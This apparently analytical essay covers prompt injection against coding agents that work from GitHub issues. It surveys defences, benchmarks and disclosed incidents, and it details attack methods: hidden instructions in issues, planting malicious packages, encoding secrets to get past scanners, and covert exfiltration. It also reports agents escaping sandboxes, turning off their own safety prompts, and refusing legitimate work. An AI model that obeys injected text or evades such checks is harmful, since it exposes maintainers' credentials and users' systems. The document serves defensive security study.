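An author filter also assigns trust to an account, regardless of who is using it. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, its comments still count as `approved`, as GitHub Next acknowledges. A hijacked outsider's account, like those suspected in the shell-command campaign of September 2026, does not automatically have standing in the target project, but a patient attacker can earn some. Under GitHub's levels, one harmless merged correction moves a stranger's later issues from `none` to `unapproved`.

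### Keeping insiders' hidden text and removing outsiders'

Projects can combine the author check with the removal of hidden text, as Nakibly and Babo recommend, so that their own agents can still coordinate through hidden comments. The filter checks who posted each item and keeps its hidden text only if the author is a member or one of the project's own bots. This removes part 5 of the date issue and any hidden approval that an outsider has copied from a real one.

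A filter that looked only at which account filed the issue would also delete the hidden comments from the project's issue template, because GitHub attributes them to whoever files the issue. Outsiders' issues would then lose any instructions to agents that the maintainers had put there. The filter can avoid this by keeping hidden text that exactly matches the template on the project's main branch.

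Scripts that read hidden markers from the stored issue need their own author check, because cleaning the model's copy leaves any forged approval in the stored issue.

Filtering by author is harder when a bot relays other people's words. A filter that trusted the Kings_Herald bot would have kept the hidden request for a million points, unless the bot also identified the requester and the filter treated that person as an outsider.

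## Relying on the model to ignore injected instructions

A project can also give the agent the whole issue and rely on the model to work out which sentences to follow. This removes no useful text, and the model can use the bug report and the code to decide, context that a separate filter rarely has. Developers can help by marking text from outsiders, ranking instructions by source, or training the model on attacks.

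### Marking and ranking the text

With spotlighting, the program that builds the prompt puts a marker before and after the outsider's text, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything between the markers as data. In the date library's prompt, the marker might be a random string such as `k7Qz`, so that an attacker who doesn't know it can't end the marked passage early and write part 5 below it as though it came from the maintainers. But the model can still follow an instruction inside the markers, and Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks nearly always succeeded.

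With an instruction hierarchy, developers train the model to defer to the higher-ranked source. The developer's standing rules usually come first, then the user's request, then text fetched by a tool. Each source has its own message, labelled by role, and well-written software prevents an outsider's text from breaking out of its message.

A hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions. If the date library's standing rules forbid the agent to reveal credentials, they override part 5. But the request for `tzshort` doesn't conflict with anything the maintainers have said, so the model can follow it without violating the hierarchy.

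Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) point out in *Hidden in the Comments* that marking and ranking both depend on the model keeping instructions and data apart. They gave ten small open models code to complete, with a comment in the code instructing them to write it insecurely. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the results had a serious or moderately serious weakness, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks without such a comment. The models had no markers or ranks to go by, so the test shows what happens without a defence. Training them to follow instructions from users made almost no difference, and such training does not by itself teach a model to distinguish instructions by who wrote them.

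### When the issue is both data and the job

If the agent's software marks the whole issue as data, a model that obeys the marking strictly has to leave out the error for unknown abbreviations, because the request for it appears only in the marked text. Most maintainers would instead want "fix this issue" to authorise whatever the fix needs, but then the model has to decide, sentence by sentence, what the fix needs. The markers may make the model more suspicious, but they cannot help it choose between part 3 and part 4, because both parts are inside the markers.

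In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three goals. The first is for the model to ignore injected content altogether. The second is for it to work with text that looks like an instruction, for example by translating it, without obeying it. The third is for it to follow an instruction in the data only when that instruction is consistent with the user's request. A coding agent needs the third, which Chen and colleagues call an open problem. They warn that an instruction can be relevant to a task even if the user hasn't authorised it.

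Their definition of prompt injection doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when somebody has told the agent which text to trust, and it excludes data whose instructions the agent should follow. They train for the easiest goal, which is to disregard injected content. Their results are among the best published, but the problem is simpler than the one in the date issue.

### Training the model on attacks

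StruQ, an early training method, put untrusted data in its own type of message and trained the model to follow only instructions outside that message. Its successor, SecAlign, trained the model on pairs of answers to the same injected text. One answer did the user's task and the other obeyed the attacker, and the training made the first more likely.

A later version, Meta-SecAlign, stopped most standard attacks but gave little protection against an attacker that could try many wordings. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in only 2.2% of cases. They then let an attacking program try up to 800 wordings for each of 80 cases, and it succeeded in 78.8% of the cases, compared with 81.3% for the same model without any such training.

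Chen and colleagues blame two features of Meta-SecAlign. One is that its training attacks all came from fixed templates. In SecPO, an attacking model proposes eight wordings for each training example, and a judge model scores how well each one works. This repeats for thirty rounds, with the attacking model trying to improve on the best wordings so far. SecPO then trains the defended model on the best of the 240 attempts.

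The other is the standard against which Meta-SecAlign measures progress. Its training method compares the model with the original, untrained model and discourages it from moving too far away. This is meant to keep the model useful, but the comparison uses injected text, on which the original model behaves badly. SecPO replaces the original with an ideal model, defined by this equation:

P_ideal(answer | text with the injection) = P_original(answer | the same text without it)

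Developers can calculate the ideal model's probabilities during training, even though nobody has that model. They put the injection into the text themselves, so they can run the original model on the text without it.

Suppose the original model chooses the attacker's answer 90% of the time when the injection is present and 0.1% of the time when it isn't, and training has so far cut the first rate to 50%. The older method uses 90% as its baseline, so it counts this as a big improvement and trains less strongly against the attacker's answer from then on. SecPO continues to train strongly against it because its baseline is 0.1%.

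After this training, the attacking program succeeded in 8.8% of the 80 cases, down from 78.8%. On AgentDyn, the benchmark by Li and colleagues in which agents have to act on what they read, the trained model completed 43 of 60 legitimate tasks, the same number as the untrained model. Most filters did worse on that benchmark. The result suggests that a model can resist injection without ignoring outside text.

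The equation also shows where the method stops working. For part 5 of the date issue, the clean text is obviously parts 1 to 4. For part 4, the clean text includes the request for `tzshort` if the package is legitimate but not if it is malicious. A developer who trained on both versions would teach the model to give two different answers to the same text.

Most of the training examples are also easy. Chen and colleagues made them by inserting an instruction from one exercise into another at random, so the injected request is usually unrelated to the user's. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the injected instruction is to give an anagram of "fire". The training did carry over to harder cases. In DTaP-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in 12 domains, attacks that closely resembled the user's task succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% for all attacks.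 With Meta-SecAlign, these similar attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time.

Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still worked and found that many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a Python installation. According to the project's README, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a helper file that used MD5, an outdated way to protect data. The agent repaired the installation and wrote the helper. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also finished the user's task, so a maintainer who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

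They expect attackers to go further and leave out the instruction. A false bug report could lead the agent to conclude that it needs a certain package. Part 4 could work this way if the author wrote only that the parser handles "JST" correctly once `tzshort` is installed.

### Malicious issues in ordinary coding agents

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested agents on malicious issues. It added harmful requests to six real issues, varying the kind of request, its placement and its wording to produce 696 variants. It ran each variant on six pairings of an agent with a model, and the agent performed the harmful action in 66.5% of the 4,176 runs.

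In *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface*, a summary of the results, Vaughan (2026) reports that the rate depended heavily on what the issue requested.

| What the issue asks the agent to do | Runs in which the agent did it |
|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's own settings to switch off safety prompts | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script, disguised as a test check | 59.8% |
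| Run a diagnostic script that starts at least 10,000 threads | 24.9% |

The first row almost exactly matches part 4 of the date issue. One of the packages was called `sympy-matrix-benchmarks`, a plausible name for something a developer of SymPy, a mathematics library, might need.

How often an agent performed the harmful action depended on the model, not on the agent software. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), by a company that sells code review, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex performed it in 84.8% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 73.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex and Sonnet 4.6 had the same rates in Cursor as in their makers' own agents, Codex Desktop and Claude Code.

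In 82.9% of the 1,400 runs that the agents blocked, the model identified the request as malicious and refused. The rest were blocked because the model treated the place where the text appeared, such as an image description, as unimportant. The agent software added no protection. Singh and colleagues also put spotlighting-style markers around the untrusted text, but the agents still performed the harmful actions.

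The injected request succeeded in 72.2% of runs whether it was in the issue, a comment, a PDF, a website or the source code. The rate was lower only for image descriptions, at 16.7%. Translating the request into Mandarin or writing it in capitals made little difference.

If rewording a request almost never changes the outcome, 696 variants provide much less evidence than 696 different issues would. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, notes that all the variants come from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, and that every run used the same instruction from the developer. The 66.5% is an average over the attacks that Singh and colleagues chose to write, and it would have been higher with more package requests and fewer thread scripts. It can't predict how often a real project's agent would fail, and all three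 models are older than the current ones.

### A test that the same model nearly passes

In results from April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 did far better on *CodeIPI*, a test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations. Each sample gives the agent a bug to fix and puts an attack in the issue, a code comment, the README or a configuration file. The attacker wants the agent to leak a planted secret, run a marked command or change a file that would affect later work.

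| Model | Attacks resisted in issue text (of 10) | In code comments (of 10) | In READMEs (of 10) | In all 35 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 8 | 8 | 10 | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 5 | 4 | 10 | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 88.6% |

In the published breakdown, Sonnet 4.6 resisted only 8 of 10 attacks in issue text. The 88.6% total is correct only if the one attack the model explicitly recognised also counts as resisted, which would make it 9 of 10.

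Inspect Evals suggests that injections in issue text and code comments are harder to resist than those in READMEs because the agent has to read issues and comments closely to do its job. This is plausible, and it would make agents that work from issues more vulnerable, but the evidence is thin. With ten attacks in each place, one changed outcome moves a score by ten percentage points, and resisting nine of ten is compatible with a true resistance rate from about 56% to almost 100%.

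The scores may also be too high. Five days after these results, the developers corrected the scoring of leaked secrets, which had not looked for them in the output of the agent's tools. A model can also resist an attack because it lacks the skill to carry it out. GPT-4o mini resisted 85.7% of the attacks, as many as GPT-4o, but completed only 44.4% of the tasks, so lack of skill may explain some of its resistance.

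### Why the results disagree

Sonnet 4.6 followed about 11% of the attacks in CodeIPI and 41% in IssueTrojanBench. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the tests. CodeIPI's prompt warned agents about injections, which probably helped a little. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of coding agents in repositories with poisoned files, found that written security rules made agents issue more warnings but hardly reduced successful attacks.

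The attacks themselves are a more likely cause. Models may refuse requests that have nothing to do with the task but follow those that look like normal development. In the replay of 43 real attacks, most were off-task and four of the five models carried out none, which fits this explanation. The attacks that survive SecPO fit it too. In a single example that Munir and colleagues chose to illustrate the point, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to let a website's users set their own administrator rights, but wrote the code when the same request appeared as a TODO comment in unfinished code.

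The IssueTrojanBench averages are consistent only if two of the six pairings used Sonnet 4.6. Agents failed to install the malicious package in 3.4% of runs overall, so even if all those failures came from Sonnet 4.6, it must have installed the package in about 90% of its runs. By the same calculation, it must have changed the safety settings in at least 54%. To average 41.1%, it must then have refused the hidden scripts and the thread scripts nearly every time.

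The model that did best overall had almost no resistance to the attack that looks most like part 4. This supports the explanation, but the results for the safety settings don't fit it well. Repairing a mathematics library never requires an agent to turn off its own safety prompts, yet the GPT models did so in at least 77% of their runs. Agents usually refused to run the diagnostic script, even though it was presented as part of the investigation.

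Whether these models follow an injected instruction may instead depend more on the action itself than on its connection to the task. Developers install packages and edit settings files all day, so a request to do either looks harmless. Starting 10,000 threads looks dangerous whatever the reason given. Singh and colleagues similarly describe Sonnet 4.6 as selectively blocking high-impact actions. If this is right, a model can be good at protecting the access token in part 5 and still be nearly useless against `tzshort`, because installing a package only looks dangerous to someone who knows what is in it.

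Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection in general, although the available comparisons are not specific to coding. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 20.8% of cases on DTaP-Bench, while the benchmark's developers found a rate of 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the gap. Neither test measured how often these models would install an unfamiliar package on a stranger's advice.

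### How resistance holds up against repeated attempts

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the model could follow injected instructions in only about one of every 2,000 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 800 attempts |
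|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent. In IssueTrojanBench, a model that refused a request usually refused rewordings of it too. An attacker who rewords one idea a hundred times may therefore gain much less than the table suggests, and may do better by trying a different idea each time.

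The tests of SecPO show the same pattern. The attacking program broke seven of the 80 cases within 800 attempts. If every attempt in every case had the same chance of success, about one in 8,700, roughly half of the successes would have come after the 400th attempt. Instead, half of the successful attacks needed no more than 96 queries to the model. Seven successes are a small sample, but they suggest that a few cases were easy to break and that the rest would have resisted many more attempts.

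A model that has resisted a particular attack a few hundred times will probably keep resisting it. But an average failure rate of 1% may mean that one kind of injected request in a hundred succeeds nearly every time.

Searching for such a request is cheap even against a trained model. SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. With cheaper attacking models, Chen and colleagues could make 800 attempts on all 80 cases for under $200. They also found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help write such attacks, but several open models still agree.

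### Refusals of legitimate work

Developers can make a model safer by making it refuse more, and its score on a test that counts only successful attacks will improve even if it also refuses legitimate tasks. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had presented as highly resistant to injection. With no attack present, it completed 42 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 50 and the much smaller Qwen model, without any defence, completed 43. Chen and colleagues examined individual runs and found that unnecessary refusals accounted for much of the shortfall.

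None of the models tested in CodeIPI refused any of its ten clean tasks, but ten tasks can't rule out a refusal rate as high as about 30%. An overcautious model would cause more trouble on legitimate issues that resemble attacks, so a better test would include some, such as a security report that quotes an injection or a well-justified request for a new package.

CodeIPI shows how hard it is to score such a test. It detects some attacks by checking whether the agent has changed certain files, including the list of packages a project requires. This works when fixing the bug requires no new package. But in the date issue, the check would record a successful attack even if `tzshort` were legitimate and the agent added it as the reporter wanted.

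Package requests succeeded 96.6% of the time in IssueTrojanBench. Developers could lower that rate sharply by training a model to refuse any unfamiliar package that an issue recommends, but the date library's maintainers would then have to add every useful new package themselves, including `tzshort` if it is what its author claims.

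## Filtering the agent's commands and outgoing messages

If the model tries to install `tzshort` or post its access token in a comment, other software can still stop the command or hold back the comment. A firewall can also limit which machines the agent contacts.

### Blocking commands and installations

A command allowlist names the programs an agent may run, sometimes with the options it may use. A filter compares the text of each command with the list and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. This suits a triage agent that only reads issues and looks up old ones. An agent that repairs the date parser has to run the line of Python in part 2, so its list must include Python. A Python program can read files, contact websites and start other programs, and the word `python` doesn't show which of these it will do. The filter could examine the line in part 2, but the agent also has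 to run the project's tests, which execute whatever code is in the repository, including code the agent has just written.

If the maintainers block every installation, the agent can't install `tzshort`, so the package can't steal anything from the runner. But the reproduction command also fails on a fresh runner, because `datelib` and its dependencies aren't installed yet. The agent gets a missing-module error and never observes the nine-hour fault.

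The maintainers can avoid this by installing the library and its existing dependencies before the agent starts, then blocking further installations. Part 2 then works. If `tzshort` is legitimate, the agent can add it to the list of required packages but can't test the result. It also can't reproduce a fault that appears only when the library is used with another package, such as a spreadsheet reader that supplies the dates. The maintainers could permit installations by name, but they would then have to judge each new package themselves.

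When a filter blocks an action, the agent may also look for another way to do the job, even if nobody is attacking it. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, to complete a task. GitHub warns that agents have a "surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for getting a job done.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows a person the command and waits for an answer. The person may have information the filter lacks, for instance that the maintainers have wanted a time-zone package for months. But the prompt shows only the name `tzshort`, not what the package does during installation, so a careful maintainer has to inspect the package separately.

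Most approval prompts are for harmless commands, and people who approve hundreds of them may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose the date library gets 50 issues a month and the agent asks for approval ten times per issue. If one issue in 2,000 is an attack, roughly the rate of hidden attacks on gemini-cli, the maintainers will answer about 20,000 prompts per attack, over more than three years. At ten seconds a prompt, they will spend almost an hour and a half a month reviewing prompts and will nearly always find no attack.

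These numbers make fatigue likely but don't measure it. The design of vendors' approval prompts is indirect evidence that constant questions are impractical. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI let a developer approve a project's folder once, then apply that approval to every later change, with no warning when somebody else's change makes the folder dangerous. Mindgard reports that the vendors confirmed that this is intended. The finding concerns what an approval covers, not how carefully people read prompts, but here too a person has formally approved something that nobody examined.

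In an automatic workflow, nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. The Hacker News (2026), citing Google's advisory, reports that Google's Gemini CLI used to automatically trust the folder it was working in when it ran unattended. Google changed this in April 2026, so users who run it unattended now have to configure that trust themselves.

### Scanning for secrets

A secret scanner checks outgoing text, such as comments, commits and logs. It searches for the exact values of known secrets, or for typical patterns like the fixed letters at the start of a GitHub token. If the agent obeys part 5 and pastes the token into its reply unchanged, the scanner will almost certainly catch it. It will rarely block a legitimate comment, because those hardly ever contain such a string.

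However, the scanner recognises a secret by its form, and an agent can write the same secret in another form. A defender can decode common encodings and scan the result, but an attacker can make up a new encoding and describe it to the agent in a sentence. The scanner could instead flag every long string that looks random, but it would then also flag Git's forty-character commit identifiers, which developers routinely quote when they discuss bugs. Confidential text, such as a private design document, has no typical pattern for the scanner to search for.

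In April 2026, Aonan Guan disclosed an attack that shows how such layers can fail together. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan called the attack Comment and Control because it uses GitHub both to deliver the instructions and to send out the stolen credentials. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review published an Anthropic key and a GitHub token as "findings" in a comment, and Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key under an issue.

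GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection. According to ThreatCluster's copy of Guan's post, GitHub had added three layers to the defences in the model and the prompt: environment filtering, secret scanning and a network firewall. Guan got past all of them and obtained four credentials. The environment filter removed credentials from the settings passed to the agent's shell commands, but the program that started those commands still held the credentials where the commands could read them. The secret scanner missed the credentials because the agent had encoded them. The agent then sent them out in an ordinary code push to GitHub, which the firewall has to allow because pushing code is the agent's job.

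The instructions reached Copilot in an HTML comment. GitHub may have added its filter for hidden text later, or the filter may not have covered this case.

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Daily AI Bites reports that Anthropic also added a warning that its review action isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. If so, Anthropic was telling projects to rely on checking who wrote the text. Google paid a bounty of $1,337. Techzine reports that GitHub first called the Copilot finding a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500. In March GitHub had published plans to give workflows a firewall and to restrict which parts of a workflow receive each secret.

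### Limits on network destinations

In GitHub's agentic workflows, the agent's web traffic passes through a proxy that allows requests only to permitted domains. If an attacker tells the agent to send the token to the attacker's website, the request fails no matter how the agent has encoded the token. The proxy also stops the agent from opening an honest reporter's link to the web page that contains the troublesome date, unless the maintainers have permitted that domain.

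Strangers can publish on many of the domains that agents need. GitHub lets maintainers permit destinations in bundles, and the Python bundle includes PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. A project that uses this bundle so that its agent can install well-known packages also lets the agent download `tzshort`, if the package's author published it on PyPI.

A request to a permitted domain can also carry data out. Novee Security, a security-testing company, found such a flaw in Claude Code. Anthropic had pre-approved the whole Hugging Face domain, where anyone can publish, for Claude Code's web-reading tool. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), requests to any page there skipped both the permission prompt and the user's own restrictions on tools. Hugging Face counts certain requests as downloads, so an attacker could have received data through these counts. The official record,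 MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), classes the flaw as a "Permissive List of Allowed Inputs". According to GitLab, Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

An agent can leak data without sending any text. If it can choose freely among 32 pages, each visit can convey five bits of information, since 2⁵ = 32, and a series of visits can convey a whole password. Willison (2026) describes a related attack on Claude's web tool, in which a hostile site learned a user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude chose to follow. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. GitHub explicitly excludes covert channels (hidden ways of passing information) from the attacks its agentic workflows are supposed to resist.

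### Checks that came too late or did not run

The Hugging Face flaw was one of several that Novee presented in August 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the company showed how a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise workflows built on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to SecurityBrief, the talk concerned products in which one stage treats something an attacker can influence as safe and passes it to a stage with more authority.

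With Claude Code, an attacker could use hidden instructions in an issue to run code on the machine that hosted the workflow. SecurityBrief quotes Anthropic's assessment that this could expose "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets".

Gemini CLI had an allowlist but didn't always apply it. PolicyLayer's *Gemini CLI* reports that auto-approve mode ignored the detailed tool lists, so a maintainer who had permitted only three harmless commands could not rely on the list to block others. The program also trusted the project's folder automatically, so an attacker's settings file could start a command on the machine before the agent's sandbox was running. Google fixed both faults on 24 April.

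SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* adds that an attacker could get Gemini CLI's credentials from the program that started the agent. Guan had found the same weakness in Copilot. Both companies had removed the secrets from one place but left a copy where the agent could read it.

OpenAI's problem was in a workflow that used two agent runs to look for duplicate issues. An attacker could cause a file to be written during one run, and the agent in the other run would then follow it as instructions. A filter on the first agent's answer would not catch this, because the harmful text was in the file and the answer itself could be acceptable. SC Media reports that all three vendors have issued fixes, but that Novee found similar configurations in over 100 public repositories. Those projects' maintainers may have to change their own workflows as well as update the vendor's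 software.

### How GitHub separates proposals from actions

GitHub designed its agentic workflows on the assumption that an attacker may already control the agent. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the agent as a process that runs in an "untrusted context". The agent can therefore only propose a change, and other jobs check the proposal and carry it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* and its description of the security architecture explain the steps. If a triage agent wants to comment on the date issue, they are as follows:

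1. The agent runs in a job that can read issues and code but can't change anything on GitHub.
2. It calls a tool with the text of its comment. The tool records the request without posting anything.
3. When the agent has finished, the workflow removes known secrets from the recorded requests.
4. A separate job gives the requests to a second agent, along with any patch and the original prompt. This agent looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops and publishes nothing.
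5. A job with write permission checks the requests against the maintainers' settings and carries out those that pass.

The checks in step 5 follow fixed rules. By default, the agent can post one comment per run, with at most 50 web addresses. The job replaces addresses on other domains with "(redacted)" and removes HTML comments, so a hijacked agent can't easily leave hidden instructions for the next one. It also disables mentions of people who aren't involved in the project or the discussion. These limits work well at preventing floods of comments and unwanted notifications.

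Adding a domain to the permitted list also affects the issue text that the agent receives, because the same list applies there. If the maintainers add PyPI so that the agent can link to a package's page, a stranger's link to `tzshort` will reach the agent intact.

No person has to review any of this. Depending on the settings, the final job may merge a pull request automatically, though GitHub labels that option experimental. Maintainers can instead use a preview mode that publishes nothing, or require a reviewer to approve the job before it receives its write credentials. For the date library, one approval per issue would replace ten, and the reviewer could read the finished comment instead of guessing what a command will do. However, the reporter would not get a reply until a reviewer was available.

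### A private file in a permitted comment

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that a comment could pass through this system and still leak private data. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and could post a comment. The agent also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

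In a public test repository, Levi opened an issue that looked like an ordinary request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, so this step involved no human decision either. The agent then fetched the README of a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

The comment followed the format rules, because the agent had permission to post one comment and posted one. A private README doesn't look like a password, so a secret scanner had nothing to detect. Only a check of what the text meant and where it came from could have stopped the comment. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi tried different wordings until a small change led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing.

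A second agent that reviews the comment has some of the same weaknesses. It normally uses the same model as the agent it checks, so wording that misleads one may mislead the other. If the reviewer reads the original prompt and that prompt includes the stranger's issue, the attacker can address both agents. The reviewer also works from saved files without access to the live repositories, which may make it harder to tell whether a paragraph is confidential.

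GitHub could prevent this particular leak without evaluating any text, by barring an agent that has read a private repository from writing to a public one. This rule would also block some legitimate work, such as a public reply that quotes a harmless error message from a private test project. In March, four months before Levi's disclosure, GitHub announced plans for controls based on whether a repository is public or private.

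### Fixed fields and free text

Filtering is much easier when the agent can only fill in a fixed field. If the date library's triage agent may choose from five labels, a program can compare its answer with the list and reject anything else. GitHub's system does this, and it also rejects labels that don't already exist in the repository. An access token isn't one of the five labels, so the program won't publish one as a label, whatever the attacker writes in part 5.

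The program can't tell whether an injected instruction influenced the agent's choice of label. For example, the attacker who targeted Microsoft's triage agent wanted it to output `allow_triage=true`, which is in the right format. A wrong label can do harm, because some projects use labels to start other workflows. GitHub lets maintainers block such labels by name or pattern, and a block takes precedence over the list of permitted labels.

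A fixed field can still leak information, but only slowly. Suppose the agent can read a secret key of 40 characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter. There are 62 possible characters, so the key contains 40 × log₂ 62, or about 238 bits.

| What the agent may return | Most information per run | Runs needed to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| One label out of five | 2.3 bits | 103 |
| Any combination of five labels | 5 bits | 48 |
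| Any combination of 20 labels | 20 bits | 12 |
| A comment in free text | More than 238 bits | 1 |

An attacker would need 48 successful injections to leak the key through a choice of five labels, and the maintainers might well notice 48 strangely labelled issues. GitHub creates a new workflow token for every job, so a workflow token would expire long before the attacker had all of it. A key that stays valid for months would be more at risk, particularly on a busy project with many labels.

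A single free-text field can undo this protection. In GitHub's system, a label request can include the agent's reason for choosing the label, and the agent could write the key there. Maintainers can exclude that field with a setting, but they then lose an explanation that could help them check the label.

A triage agent can often manage without free text. The maintainers could write ten standard replies, such as a request for the version number, and let the agent pick one. The agent could no longer ask the date issue's author an unusual question, for example whether the date was copied from a web page, but nobody could use its replies to publish a token. A coding agent can't work from a list like this, because a patch is free text. By default, GitHub's system accepts patches of up to four megabytes.

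## Checking the patch before it is merged

A merged patch can do more damage than a leaked token, because it runs later with other people's privileges. If a bank uses the date library to read its payment records, code planted in the parser can access whatever the bank's program can access. Restrictions on the agent's runner do not apply to that code when it runs in the bank's program.

Before the maintainers merge the repair, they can run tests, scan the code for dangerous patterns (static analysis), check new packages, and have a model or a person review the change. Each check compares the patch with something different. The last column below assumes that `tzshort` is malicious and that the agent added it.

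| Check | What it compares the patch with | Faults it can find | Result for the date issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Behaviour that developers specified earlier | Features that the patch breaks | Passes, because old dates still work |
| New tests for the repair | The issue | A missing or incomplete repair | Passes, because "JST" now works |
| Static analysis | Patterns of dangerous code | Known risky operations | Passes, because the patch only imports a package |
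| Dependency check | Lists of malicious and vulnerable packages | Packages that somebody has already reported | Passes if the package is new |
| Review by a model | The issue, the nearby code and general security knowledge | Suspicious code that no rule covers | May question the package or accept the author's reason for it |
| Review by a person | The same, plus knowledge of the project | Unwanted features as well as faults | Depends on whether the reviewer opens the package |

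A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones, so it can't detect behaviour that those inputs never trigger. Incorrect patches often pass even without an attack. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches by an early agent, in which 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. In a later study of three systems, 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect.

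Security tests have the same weakness. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in one vulnerability-repair benchmark under the benchmark's original tests. Each task had only one input that triggered the fault, so a patch could pass by suppressing that crash without fixing the fault. The model may also have remembered the developers' published repairs.

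Dependency checks have to do more than confirm that a package exists, because an attacker may have registered it expecting an agent to ask for it. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security organisation OWASP, warns that coding assistants often suggest packages that don't exist, and that attackers watch for these names and register them. To judge `tzshort`, the maintainers would have to look at who publishes it, how old it is and what it contains.

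### The issue as the standard of correctness

A reviewer needs a description of what a patch should do to judge whether it is correct. For most repairs, that description is the issue text, and in an attack, the attacker wrote that text.

The Kings_Herald request shows how checking a patch can go wrong. Suppose the agent builds the new command, adds the million points and writes a test confirming that the points arrive. The test passes, and a second model compares the patch with the full text of the issue and finds every requirement implemented. If the agent had left out the reward, this reviewer might have sent the patch back as incomplete.

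The review shows that the patch does what the issue requests. The patch is acceptable only if the request is too, and nobody has checked the request. In a malicious specification, the harm is part of the requested repair, so comparing the patch with the issue more carefully only makes the reviewer more confident in a harmful patch.

Comparing the patch with the issue still catches additions that the issue doesn't mention, for instance when the agent has followed an instruction in a poisoned README. It can also catch hidden requests if the reviewer uses the issue text shown on the web page, because that text wouldn't explain the million points.

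A reviewer also cannot distrust an issue just because it tells the agent how to write the code. Honest reporters often include a complete solution, which helps. In the analysis of 251 patches, about a third of the issue descriptions contained one.

### The FCV study

In *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often an attacker can exploit this. They call the resulting patch “functionally correct yet vulnerable” (FCV).

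They used SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests for each repair, and paired three coding agents with four models. For each of the 12 pairs, they kept only the issues that the pair could already solve. They added a suggestion to each issue, worded as ordinary developer advice and justified by a purpose such as better logging or more flexibility. An agent that followed it would introduce one of four well-known types of vulnerability. The attacker had no access to the agent and only one attempt. An attack succeeded if the patch passed all the tests and contained the intended vulnerability.

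| Type of vulnerability | Average success over the 12 pairs | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information stored where outsiders can read it | 37% | 15.0% and 56.3% |
| A web page that runs a stranger's script | 5% | 0% and 27.4% |
| Input that the program runs as code | 3% | 0% and 13.8% |
| SQL injection | 1% | 0% and 2.8% |

The highest figure, 56.3%, is for Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent. The average over all four types was about 12%. Peng and colleagues think information exposure worked so much better because extra logging looks helpful, while models have learned that running input as code is dangerous. This matches IssueTrojanBench, where agents readily installed packages but usually refused to start thousands of threads.

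Even without any attack, between 4.3% and 6.0% of the working patches from the simplest agent had a security weakness, depending on the model.

One of the four language models under test also decided which patches were vulnerable. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025), which describes a rival attack, objects that Peng and colleagues' method can't guarantee that the planted code is exploitable. The percentages are therefore better evidence that agents follow bad advice than of how many exploitable vulnerabilities an attacker would get.

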